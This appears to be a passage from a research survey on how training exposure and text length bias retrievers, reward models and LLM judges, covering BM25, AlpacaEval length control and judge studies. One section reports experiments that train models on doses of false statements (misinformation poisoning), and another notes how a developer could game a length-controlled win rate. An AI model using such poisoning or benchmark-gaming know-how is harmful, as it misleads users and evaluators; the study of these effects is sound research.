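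Valentini and colleagues looked for the same kind of signal in real retrievers, which represent each document as a list of numbers. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers alone, without a question, whether a document had been marked as relevant. On most benchmarks it did better than chance on documents outside its training data, though only barely on two scientific ones. The scores derived from three different retrievers were moderately correlated (0.49 to 0.69).

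Documents with higher scores also tended to rank higher. To check whether other features of the documents explained this, the researchers paired Wikipedia paragraphs from the top tenth of scores with paragraphs from the bottom tenth that were similar in length and other respects. A language model then wrote questions for each paragraph. All three retrievers ranked the high-scoring paragraphs considerably higher, while the gap for BM25 was much smaller. The tag experiment shows that labels can cause such a gap. The evidence from real retrievers is weaker, because the paired paragraphs may still differ in ways the matching missed.

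The favoured documents tend to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream subjects, while short or fragmentary texts on niche subjects tend to score low. In Natural Questions, the source of MKQA's questions, the documents marked as relevant are often the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. If a smaller Wikipedia edition has more short and incomplete articles, a retriever that favours full summaries will rank that edition lower, which could look like a language preference even if the retriever is not sensitive to language.

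Language could also act as the tag. Valentini and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open, since all their data are in English. The result with the evenly distributed tag suggests that a retriever would learn to treat English as a sign of relevance only if English were more common among the relevant training examples than among the irrelevant ones, however much English the training data contained overall.

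## How often an item appeared in training

Park and colleagues remove structural priors that describe a benchmark and its document collection, but these priors don't include how often an item appeared in training. Mozafari and colleagues measured this frequency in the OLMo corpus to test the common explanation that language models rank famous names highly because those names appear more often in their training data.

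### Counting names in the OLMo corpus

Mozafari and colleagues randomly drew 5,000 items of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) from Wikidata, an open database of facts. Wikidata also lists aliases for items, but some are useless for counting. For example, "us" is an alias of the United States but is usually a pronoun in running text. The researchers therefore used GPT-4.1 to keep only the aliases that refer to a single item, then counted how often each item's name and remaining aliases occur in the corpus.

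For each type, the researchers kept the 200 items with the highest exposure and the 200 with the lowest, for a total of 2,000 items. They dropped the rest to save computing time. Comparing every pair among 5,000 items of each type would have taken about 750 million prompts, compared with 4.8 million for 400 items of each type.

Two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, then judged popularity in two ways. One was the direct rating from 0 to 1,000 described earlier. In the other, the model read two names, picked the more popular one and gave a short reason. The majority of three answers decided the winner.

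The Bradley–Terry model turned these results into a ranking. Its best-fitting scores make each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. If three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first should beat the second 73% of the time and the third 88% of the time, so its expected total from those two comparisons is 1.61 wins. When every item meets every other item equally often, as here, the model gives the same order as a simple count of wins. The formula matters more when some items have faced stronger opponents than others.

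The researchers used views of each item's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to December 2024, when the training data ends, as an outside measure of popularity. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with exposure, averaged over the five types. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the items in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | All items | Least frequent 200 | Most frequent 200 |
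|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Direct rating, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Pairwise comparison, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Direct rating, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise comparison, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that training exposure shapes the models' judgements more than real-world popularity does. They note that the agreement between judgements and exposure is strongest for the larger model and persists among rare items, where pageviews have almost no relation to exposure.

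### What these correlations leave open

The study doesn't report the correlation between the models' judgements and pageviews, which is needed to show that the judgements follow exposure more closely than pageviews. It instead compares the judgements' correlation with exposure (0.795) to the pageviews' correlation with exposure (0.755), which shows only that the judgements track exposure better than pageviews do. Given those two figures, the missing correlation could lie anywhere between 0.20 and almost 1. If it is above 0.795, the judgements follow pageviews more closely than exposure, and the study's conclusion is wrong. Mozafari and colleagues have released their data, so the correlation would be easy to calculate.

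Sampling only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent items also inflates the overall correlations. A measure that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the items within each group at random would still have a rank correlation of 0.75 with exposure, because the difference between the groups accounts for three quarters of the variance in the ranks. The correlations for pageviews and the 32B model's direct ratings are almost exactly that. Including the 4,600 items in the middle would probably lower them. The correlations within each group have the opposite problem, because the narrow range of exposure makes any relation harder to see.

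Among the rare items, the 32B model's correlation averages 0.308 and ranges from 0.137 for people to 0.481 for products. With 200 items, a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the result for people may be due to chance. Mozafari and colleagues take the very low figure for pageviews (0.101) as a sign that pageviews are unreliable for obscure items. The exposure counts could equally be unreliable, because an obscure person may share a name with several others, and a count of the name would include them all.

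Even a perfect correlation between exposure and a model's judgements would not show that exposure caused them. Famous people have more written about them, so any model that has learned who is famous will give judgements that correlate with exposure, even if it learned this from descriptions such as "best-selling" and not from the number of mentions. The larger model's closer agreement with exposure would then only mean that it had learned more. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between groups of names that differ in exposure, such as Western and Arab names.

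A model that ranks a world-famous singer above a village councillor for popularity has answered correctly, so the ranking doesn't show that it prefers famous names. Evidence of a preference would have to come from a task where fame is irrelevant, such as choosing between two equally good sources.

### Frequent words in reward models

Reward models come closer to measuring approval. To build one, developers ask people which of two answers to the same request they prefer, then train a language model to give the preferred answer a higher score, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then use the scores to adjust a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, called its base model, that has already learned from a large corpus, so how often an item appeared in that corpus could affect the reward model's scores.

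Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma) as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", then checked whether words that are more frequent in English received higher scores.

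Positive words are more common in English than negative ones and make better answers to two of the three questions. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis that controlled for each word's sentiment, using lists of words that experts had rated positive or negative. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which frequent words scored significantly higher.

| Question | Without the control | With the control for sentiment |
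|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues liken the result to the "mere-exposure effect" in psychology, in which people come to like things more the more often they encounter them. They write that controlling for sentiment did not abolish the effect, but with that control most models show it only for "worst". For "best", it disappears in eight of the ten models. Some of those losses may be due to a smaller sample, since the analysis that controls for sentiment can use only words with a sentiment rating. The table also counts significant results, which is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

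Scores for common words rise even when the question asks for the "worst" thing, which is hard to explain as liking. If a reward model liked common words, it should score them lower as answers to that question. The pattern looks more like a bonus for any word to which the base model assigns a high probability. This is close to what Christian and colleagues suspect when they describe a "leakage" from the base model into the scores. The bonus is only a tendency, since one model's top answers to the "greatest" question include "sonder", an obscure word that a writer coined in 2012.

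A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), tests whether biases pass from the base model to the reward model. Reward models built on Llama differ systematically from those built on Gemma in the values expressed by the words they score highly. The two base models show the same differences in the probabilities they assign to words. The differences also reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. This is good evidence that reward models inherit something from pre-training, but it doesn't show that word frequency is the cause, because Llama and Gemma differ in much else, including their design and the content of their training data.

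### Copied word order or a general rule

Exposure might lead a model to repeat the exact phrases it has read most often, or to learn a general rule from many phrases and apply it to others. Fixed word pairs help to separate these two effects. English speakers say "bread and butter" partly because they have always heard it in that order and partly because of general tendencies, such as putting the shorter word first.

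Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025) studied 594 such pairs in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*. They used Google's published phrase counts to find the share of each pair's occurrences that were in alphabetical order, and gave each pair a second score for the order that the general tendencies predict. They then measured the probability that eight language models assigned to each order, and ran a regression on both numbers and the pair's overall frequency. In every model, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion, the observed order had a clear effect, which was stronger for frequent pairs. The general tendencies had no clear effect in any model, whereas people rely on them for pairs they have seldom heard.

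The study can't rule out that the models have learned the rule. Houghton and colleagues estimated the training counts from Google's figures, and a pair that a student has heard once, such as "alibis and excuses", may be familiar to a model trained on trillions of tokens. They also tested no pairs that were new to the models, and a model that has learned the rule may not need it for pairs it was trained on.

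If models simply copied frequencies, they would give a probability of 80% to an order that a corpus uses 80% of the time. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models, with 75 pairs of concepts in each of eight languages. The models often preferred the order that is more common in the corpora, especially where one order is strongly established, but they matched the strength of that preference less well. The closest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an average distance of 0.076 from the corpus figures on a measure where 0 means identical, which is at least the distance between an 80:20 split and an even one.

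The match was closest in Chinese and Japanese. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to many pairs in those languages almost always occurring in one order, so a model does well just by getting the direction right. Their counts, like those of Houghton and colleagues, come from outside corpora, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences between those corpora and the models' training data.

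### Rare words in matched sentences

Exposure can change the scores of both options without changing which one scores higher. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) shows this with pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist". A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each of the 67 kinds of contrast in an existing benchmark, White and Arase generated 1,000 pairs with common words, 1,000 with rare words and 1,000 with very rare words.

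Every model assigned steadily lower probabilities to sentences as their words became rarer. But in the seven base models, accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower for very rare words than for common ones. The two sentences in a pair have almost the same rare words, so most of the effect of rarity cancels out when they are compared.

The losses occur mostly in contrasts that require knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be used in the passive or whether a noun refers to a man or a woman. For example, a model can know that "bhikkhuni" takes "herself" only if it has learned that the word means a Buddhist nun. Contrasts in word form, such as singular and plural agreement, had a median gain of 0.4 points.

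Exposure seems most likely to distort a preference score when one item appeared in training far more often than the other, as with a famous name and an obscure one. Comparing two equally frequent names avoids most of this distortion, but matching frequencies won't help if the model knows too little about either item to judge them.

### Editing the training corpus

Items that differ in exposure usually differ in other ways too. Famous people have done notable things, and common words tend to be positive. Researchers can't tell from a correlation which of these differences causes a preference. They can find out by changing the training data while keeping the rest of the training the same, because a consistent change in the preference must then come from the edit. This requires training models from scratch, so the models are usually small.

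Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, did this for dative sentences such as "I gave the dog a bone", which can also take the form "I gave a bone to the dog". English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. The researchers trained models with 125 million parameters on about 88 million words, then tested them on 2,000 pairs of sentences. They measured the short-first preference as the correlation between the difference in phrase length and the form to which the model assigned the higher probability. In the table, a positive figure means a preference for putting the shorter phrase first.

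| Training corpus | Short-first preference |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 |
| Every dative included in both forms | 0.33 |
| Datives removed | 0.24 |
| All sentences with two phrases after the verb removed | 0.22 |
| Every dative switched to its other form | −0.03 |

Switching every dative eliminated the preference, so exposure to these sentences clearly matters. But more than half of the correlation persisted in models trained on text with the datives filtered out. Automatic filters miss some sentences, so the researchers estimated how many datives remained and added a similar number in the unusual order to offset them. Leftover datives are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

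In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues tested where the remaining preference came from. They took the corpus without datives and similar sentences, and rearranged the phrases in every remaining sentence, either by length or at random. Models trained with short phrases first had a short-first preference in datives. The preference was no longer significant with random order, and it reversed with long phrases first and the main word of each phrase last. The short-first preference in datives can therefore come from the general word order of the language. Worse learning from rearranged text does not seem to explain these results, because the models trained with long phrases first predicted new text better than those trained on random order, but had a weaker short-first preference.

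In ordinary English, datives and other sentences both tend to put short phrases first, so a correlation could not have shown how much of the models' preference came from each. Editing the training text could, at least roughly. It also established that exposure causes the preference, though whether a preference learned this way counts as a distortion is a separate question. Including every dative in both forms should have taught the models that order doesn't matter, yet it left a stronger preference than removing all datives. Perhaps the models that had read datives were better at processing them.

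Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) found a similar result for phrases such as "these two dogs" in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*. They edited a 100-million-token Wikipedia corpus so that no noun had more than one modifier of the kinds they were studying. For example, "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". Models trained on this corpus still assigned a higher probability to the normal order in 70–76% of 150 test items.

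The number of times each kind of modifier appeared in the corpus doesn't explain where the preference was strongest. It was strongest for words like "these" combined with numbers, at 80–94% of items, although the corpus had only 124,000 modifiers like "these" and 1.3 million numbers, compared with 4.2 million adjectives. The researchers also tested whether models put a modifier nearer the noun when the two often occur together, but this didn't explain the preferences either, and their source remains unknown.

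These findings seem to conflict with those of Houghton and colleagues, whose models showed no sign of using a general rule. Differences in training data may explain this. Common word pairs are short and fixed, so a model can memorise them. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld removed every example that their models could have memorised, so the models could form a preference only by generalising. A model might generalise only when it has no memorised example to copy. Testing models on word pairs missing from their training data would help to settle this, and Houghton and colleagues plan to do so with OLMo.

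### Adding statements in measured doses

Experiments that remove training text show whether exposure matters, and adding text in measured amounts can also show the size of the effect. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained small Qwen2.5 models on short statements about the capitals of 43 countries, with 465 true statements for each country. For 11 of the countries, they added between 100 and 1,000 false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. For the control models, they replaced each false statement with an extra true one.

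To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the false and true capitals. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the false capital's share rose from 0.17 at the lowest dose to 0.61 at the highest, while in the control models it stayed below 0.1. These shares are close to the proportion of false statements among the added training statements about the same capital, which is 18% at the lowest dose (100 out of 565) and 68% at the highest (1,000 out of 1,465).

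The model's choices changed much more abruptly. In direct questions, it favoured the false capital 54.5% of the time at a dose of 500 and 100% of the time at 1,000. A forced choice records only which option is more probable, so a gradual effect of exposure can look sudden. A preference reported as 100% may reflect probabilities of about 60 to 40.

False statements made up a far larger share of the training text than most false claims would in ordinary training data. The share was about 21% at 500 statements per country and 35% at 1,000. More exposure also doesn't always have more effect. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. A model trained on 25 false passages repeated the arrest claim in 6 of 12 answers, while its counterpart trained on 100 repeated it in 5 of 12. This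 was a single run, so it shows only that a larger dose can't be assumed to have a larger effect.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the task. Tian and Rizoiu devised a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is among four named cities. They tested eight models at the dose of 1,000. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital in 96–100% of cases, but in the game the false card won only 3–21% of the time, 2–14 percentage points more than with the control models. Measuring the preference with direct questions alone would greatly overestimate its influence on decisions.

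After training on false capitals, a larger Qwen model scored 4.4 points lower on a broad test of knowledge. A control model trained on true capitals scored only 0.3 points higher than that, so most of the drop came from the extra training. Without the control, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the false content.

The order of training data can matter as well as the amount. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about certain capitals in place of all the true ones, then trained it on the true ones. When asked directly, the model again favoured the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons. In the game, however, it picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88.4% for models that received the same correction without the false training. Models first trained on the false statements alongside the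 true ones still picked the right card 82.7% of the time after correction. Total counts can't fully describe exposure if the effect of the same facts depends on what the model was trained on earlier.

Counts also don't capture the text around an item. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on invented biographies in which two sources gave conflicting facts about the same person. The model tended to favour facts from formal texts, choosing those in newspaper-style biographies over those in novel-style ones in 64% of cases. The researchers suspected this was because formal texts had more often agreed with the rest of the model's training data.

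They tested this with made-up newspaper names, which could have no reputation from earlier training. Two groups of newspapers contributed the same number of biographies, but the researchers varied how many other texts supported each group's facts. When support was equal, the model favoured neither group. When more texts supported one group's facts, the model also came to favour that group's facts about other people, for whom there were no supporting texts. Counting how often each name appeared would have predicted no preference, because both groups had equal exposure. Similarly, in Valentini and colleagues' experiment with tagged documents, a tag affected the retrievers only when it was more common among the relevant documents.

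## Length of passages and answers

Two passages in the same language and on the same subject can get different scores because one is longer. Search engineers were correcting for length in the 1990s, and the problem has returned in neural retrievers and in language models that judge answers. Length is harder to correct for than a language's share of a collection, because a longer text may contain more of what the reader needs.

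### Relevance and retrieval at each length

A search engine that scores documents by the words they share with a query favours long documents, because they tend to repeat words more often and they contain more distinct words that might match. Engineers offset this with length normalisation, which divides each word's weight by a factor that grows with the document's length.

Singhal, Buckley and Mitra (1996), in *Pivoted Document Length Normalization*, devised a way to tell whether a search system corrects too weakly or too strongly for document length. They sorted 741,856 documents by length into bins of a thousand. Human assessors had found 9,805 relevant documents for fifty queries. The researchers calculated each bin's share of these relevant documents and its share of the top thousand results for each query. If a system handles length well, the two shares should be about equal in every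 bin. With cosine normalisation, then the most common method, short documents had a larger share of the results than of the relevant documents, while most long documents had a smaller one.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that long documents make up 10% of a collection, 20% of the relevant documents and 15% of the results. The system seems to favour long documents by a factor of 1.5 when compared with the collection, but it retrieves only three quarters as many as it should when compared with the relevant documents. In the 80/20 example, the two baselines were the same because all documents were equally relevant, but relevance usually varies with length. *Document Length Normalization* (1996) reports that in TREC, the collection that Singhal and colleagues used, users are more likely to judge a document relevant the longer it is. A system that retrieves all lengths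 at equal rates will therefore miss useful documents.

To correct cosine normalisation, Singhal and colleagues find the point where the relevance and retrieval curves cross, which they call the pivot, and adjust the factor on either side of it:

new factor = (1 − slope) × pivot + slope × old factor

The pivot was the average factor in the collection, 13.36. With a slope of 0.7, a long document's factor of 20 falls to 18.0 and a short document's factor of 8 rises to 9.6. A lower factor means a higher score, so the long document's score rises and the short one's falls. The adjustment raised average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, by 10.7%. The slope of 0.7 had worked best on 150 other queries, and the best slope for these fifty queries would have added only one point more.

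The correction went too far for documents over 20,000 bytes, more than six times the average, which appeared in the results too often. The method also depends on the relevance labels. If assessors mostly saw documents returned by earlier systems, and those systems favoured long documents, the relevance curve would be biased towards long documents too.

### The length term in BM25

BM25, the word-matching formula that Valentini and colleagues used for comparison, has a similar correction built in. Its score for one query word is:

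score = rarity weight × (k + 1) × f / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average length in the collection. The rarity weight is higher for words that occur in few documents. The constant k limits how much repetition can add to the score, and b controls the strength of the length correction, much as the slope does in pivoted normalisation. Common values are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

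The table gives the score for one word, leaving out the rarity weight, with three values of b.

| Occurrences | Length relative to average | b = 0 | b = 0.75 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.83 | 1.63 | 1.57 |

For the document of twice the average length with three occurrences, the calculation at b = 0.75 is 2.2 × 3 / (3 + 1.2 × 1.75) = 6.6/5.1, or 1.29.

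A document may be long because it is wordy or because it covers more. Setting BM25's parameter b to 1 treats extra length as wordiness, so a document with twice the average length and twice as many occurrences of a search term scores the same as a document of average length. Setting b to 0 ignores length, so the extra occurrences count in full. The usual value is between the two, and a BM25 system's apparent preference for long or short documents depends partly on the value its engineers chose.

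### Short passages in neural retrievers

Neural retrievers have no explicit length term, but length can still affect their scores. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this on dense retrievers, which represent each document as a single list of numbers. They used 250 questions based on facts in Wikipedia articles. For each question, they compared a document containing only the answer sentence with one that continued with other sentences from the article, leaving out any that mentioned the question's subject or the answer.

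In one example, the question is which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to. The short document states that it is an episode of *The Simpsons*, and the long one adds the broadcast date and a plot summary. All the dense retrievers scored the short documents significantly higher. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest a "pollution effect", in which unrelated sentences dilute the evidence when the retriever compresses the document into a single list of numbers.

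The reported t-statistics divide the average difference in score by its standard error. They show that the difference is consistent, but don't measure how many places a longer document would lose in a real ranking. Both documents also contain the answer, and a person with that question might well choose the single sentence too.

Favouring short documents does more harm when they lack the answer. In another test, the short document repeated the subject's name and added a sentence without the answer, while the long one had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. This result can't be attributed to length alone, because the short document also used the name more often and nearer the beginning. Compressing each document into one list of numbers can't fully explain it either, because ColBERT,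 a retriever that keeps a separate list for each word or piece of a word, chose the right document in only 7.6% of cases.

Fayyaz and colleagues separated the effects of repetition and length, and found that scores rose with the number of times a document named the subject and fell with the document's length. Longer documents usually name their subject more often, so in ordinary documents the two effects tend to offset each other. A simple correlation between length and score could therefore be close to zero even if both effects were strong.

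Fayyaz and colleagues also examined 60 retrieval errors and identified a long document as a problem in 33 of them (55%). It is hard to tell whether that share is unusually high without knowing how common long documents were among the successful searches.

Fayyaz and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Valentini and colleagues, despite an apparent conflict: the retrievers in the latter study favoured complete summaries over short fragments. Fayyaz and colleagues kept the answer the same and added text unrelated to the question, whereas a short passage in a natural collection often contains less information. A retriever could penalise irrelevant text and still rank fragments low.

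### Removing length from a win rate

Language models that judge answers have more often shown the opposite tendency, favouring longer texts. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, gives a model 805 instructions and has a judge compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline, so its own win rate was 50% by definition. When researchers told it to answer concisely, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%.

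Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term stands for the general difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is:

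length term = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on that model. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off below 1, so each further increase in length has less effect.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76 and the length term is 0.61. The sum is 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. If the answer is two standard deviations longer, the chance rises only to 59%. Setting the difference in length to zero removes the length term and leaves −0.4, which gives a 40% chance. The average of these corrected probabilities over all instructions is the length-controlled win rate.

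A developer could exploit this correction by cutting answers short wherever the model performs badly. The regression would then attribute the poor results to length, and setting the length difference to zero would restore the lost wins. Dubois and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model term first.

The table shows win rates when researchers told each model to be concise or detailed.

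| Model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

The correction removes most of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap shrinks only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 it grows slightly. Dubois and colleagues report a larger improvement, with the spread between prompts falling from 25% to 10%, because they measure the spread relative to win rates, which are higher after the correction. The remaining gaps may not be a failure, because a request for brevity may also lead a model to leave out something useful, and a good judge's scores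 should reflect that.

Correcting the scores for length brings the leaderboard closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards rises from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models in the comparison, the p-value for this improvement is 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Chatbot Arena voters may also favour long answers, so a high correlation doesn't show that the length effect has gone.

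Length is a mediator in this regression, because the model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. Dubois and colleagues remove this indirect effect because they regard it as undesirable. But the length term can't distinguish padding from content. If a model's longer answers are also more complete, the regression attributes the advantage of completeness to length and removes it as well.

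### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate these advantages by treating the quality of an answer as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate by conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

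GPT-4 did not reward length alone when researchers had it compare altered versions of its answers with its normal ones. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Wordy answers full of loosely related detail also lost, although their entropy was similar to that of the normal answers. When the researchers asked for more or less detail, the detailed answers beat the normal ones, which beat the concise ones.

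These tests do not separate the two components as cleanly as the definitions do. The prompts for concise and detailed answers do not restrict desirability, so a detailed answer may also be more accurate or better organised. Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful information, because an irrelevant remark can be as unpredictable as a relevant one.

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca to remove the effect of length from win rates. It replaces AlpacaEval's single reference answer with several of different lengths, and the judge compares each answer with the reference from the same length range. This requires no formula for how length affects the verdict, whereas Dubois and colleagues have to assume the tanh curve. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, their regression has no equal-length comparisons in its data, so the corrected win rate depends heavily on that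 curve.

Matching answers by length has its own weakness, because models that write answers of different lengths are compared with different GPT-4 answers. If GPT-4's long answers are unusually good but its short ones are mediocre, a model that writes short answers will win more easily. AdapAlpaca also doesn't reward a model for choosing a suitable length. An essay written in reply to a simple question is compared with another essay, even if one sentence would have been better than both.

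Hu and colleagues used both benchmarks to study direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They compared versions of the TÜLU 2 model with and without this training, at three sizes. The training raised win rates on both benchmarks, and raised them more on AlpacaEval. Part of the apparent improvement on AlpacaEval came from longer answers.

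### Length effects in recent judges

Recent studies disagree about whether judges still favour long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts have compared in pairs. The correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The paper concludes that the bias has become very small, at least with the one set of judging instructions it used.

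In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five older models on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The expansion was meant to add nothing of value, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues tested the same five models, so the results are directly comparable.

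| Judge | Correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs, chance could shift Soumik's scores by up to about 0.28, so only the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly differ from zero. Those two scores are still hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.0011 and 0.0025.

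Differences between the tests explain some of this. MT-Bench answers come from different models and often differ in quality, and those quality differences may decide most verdicts. Soumik's pairs are supposed to have equal content, so length has more influence. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also pairs answers with the same meaning but different lengths, and finds that judges of answers about images are more vulnerable to wordiness than to answer order.

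The correlations on MT-Bench are still surprisingly low. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 judges fall between 0.0004 and 0.0103. Even an unbiased judge should show a clear positive correlation if longer answers tend to be better, as Hu and colleagues' results suggest. The low figures could come from how Norman and colleagues combine results. They show the judge each pair in both orders, and a real effect would cancel out if the sign of the length difference didn't change when the answers swapped places. Checking their raw verdicts would settle this. Until then, the low figures are weak evidence that the bias has disappeared.

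### When a longer answer deserves to win

Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 88–100% of cases, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had slightly favoured the shorter answers in the other test. Preferring the longer answer is clearly right here because the shorter one is unfinished, whereas pasting the same answer three times should clearly earn no extra credit.

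Most differences in length fall between these extremes, and the value of extra detail depends on the reader. Someone who asks for a country's capital needs only its name, while someone learning to treat a burn may need several steps and a warning. Win rates don't account for reading time, so a judge can reward detail that many readers would rather skip.

A preference for Soumik's expanded answers is likewise a bias only if the added text is worthless, and making an answer 2.8 times as long may accidentally add a helpful example. He checked a similar assumption about formatting by asking two people to compare answers with the same content in plain text and in markdown, which adds headings and lists. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. A similar check on the expanded answers would show how much of Llama's +0.44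 is a bias.

People's choices are a better baseline than an even split between long and short answers. If people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and a judge does so in 75%, the judge's excess is 15 points, and forcing it down to 50% would overcorrect. Singhal and colleagues reasoned the same way about relevant documents. But people can favour length for poor reasons. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncontrolled because they had found similar biases in people, and developers then learned to raise their models' scores with longer answers.

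When a benchmark has correct answers, a researcher can measure length bias without assuming that long and short answers are equally good. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60% has a bias of 20 percentage points. A judge with 70% accuracy in both cases has no length bias, even if most of the right answers are long.

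The same study shows how a benchmark can hide this kind of bias. It examines judges that favour the more informative answer, which is usually the longer one, even when the image shows it is wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the judges were over 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data, so much of the judges' original accuracy may have come from the mix of cases.

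### Characters and writing systems

Length also affects scores that involve no judge. *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings* (Chirkova, Rau and colleagues, 2024) introduced the three-character accuracy measure from the MKQA experiments, partly because languages spell the same name differently. The measure doesn't penalize extra text, so a system that writes longer answers has more chances to include the right sequences.

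Character counts are hard to compare across languages because a Chinese character usually carries much more meaning than a Latin letter. Chirkova and colleagues report that the median Wikipedia passage has 624 characters in English, 208 in Japanese and 206 in Chinese. Part of this threefold difference comes from the writing systems.

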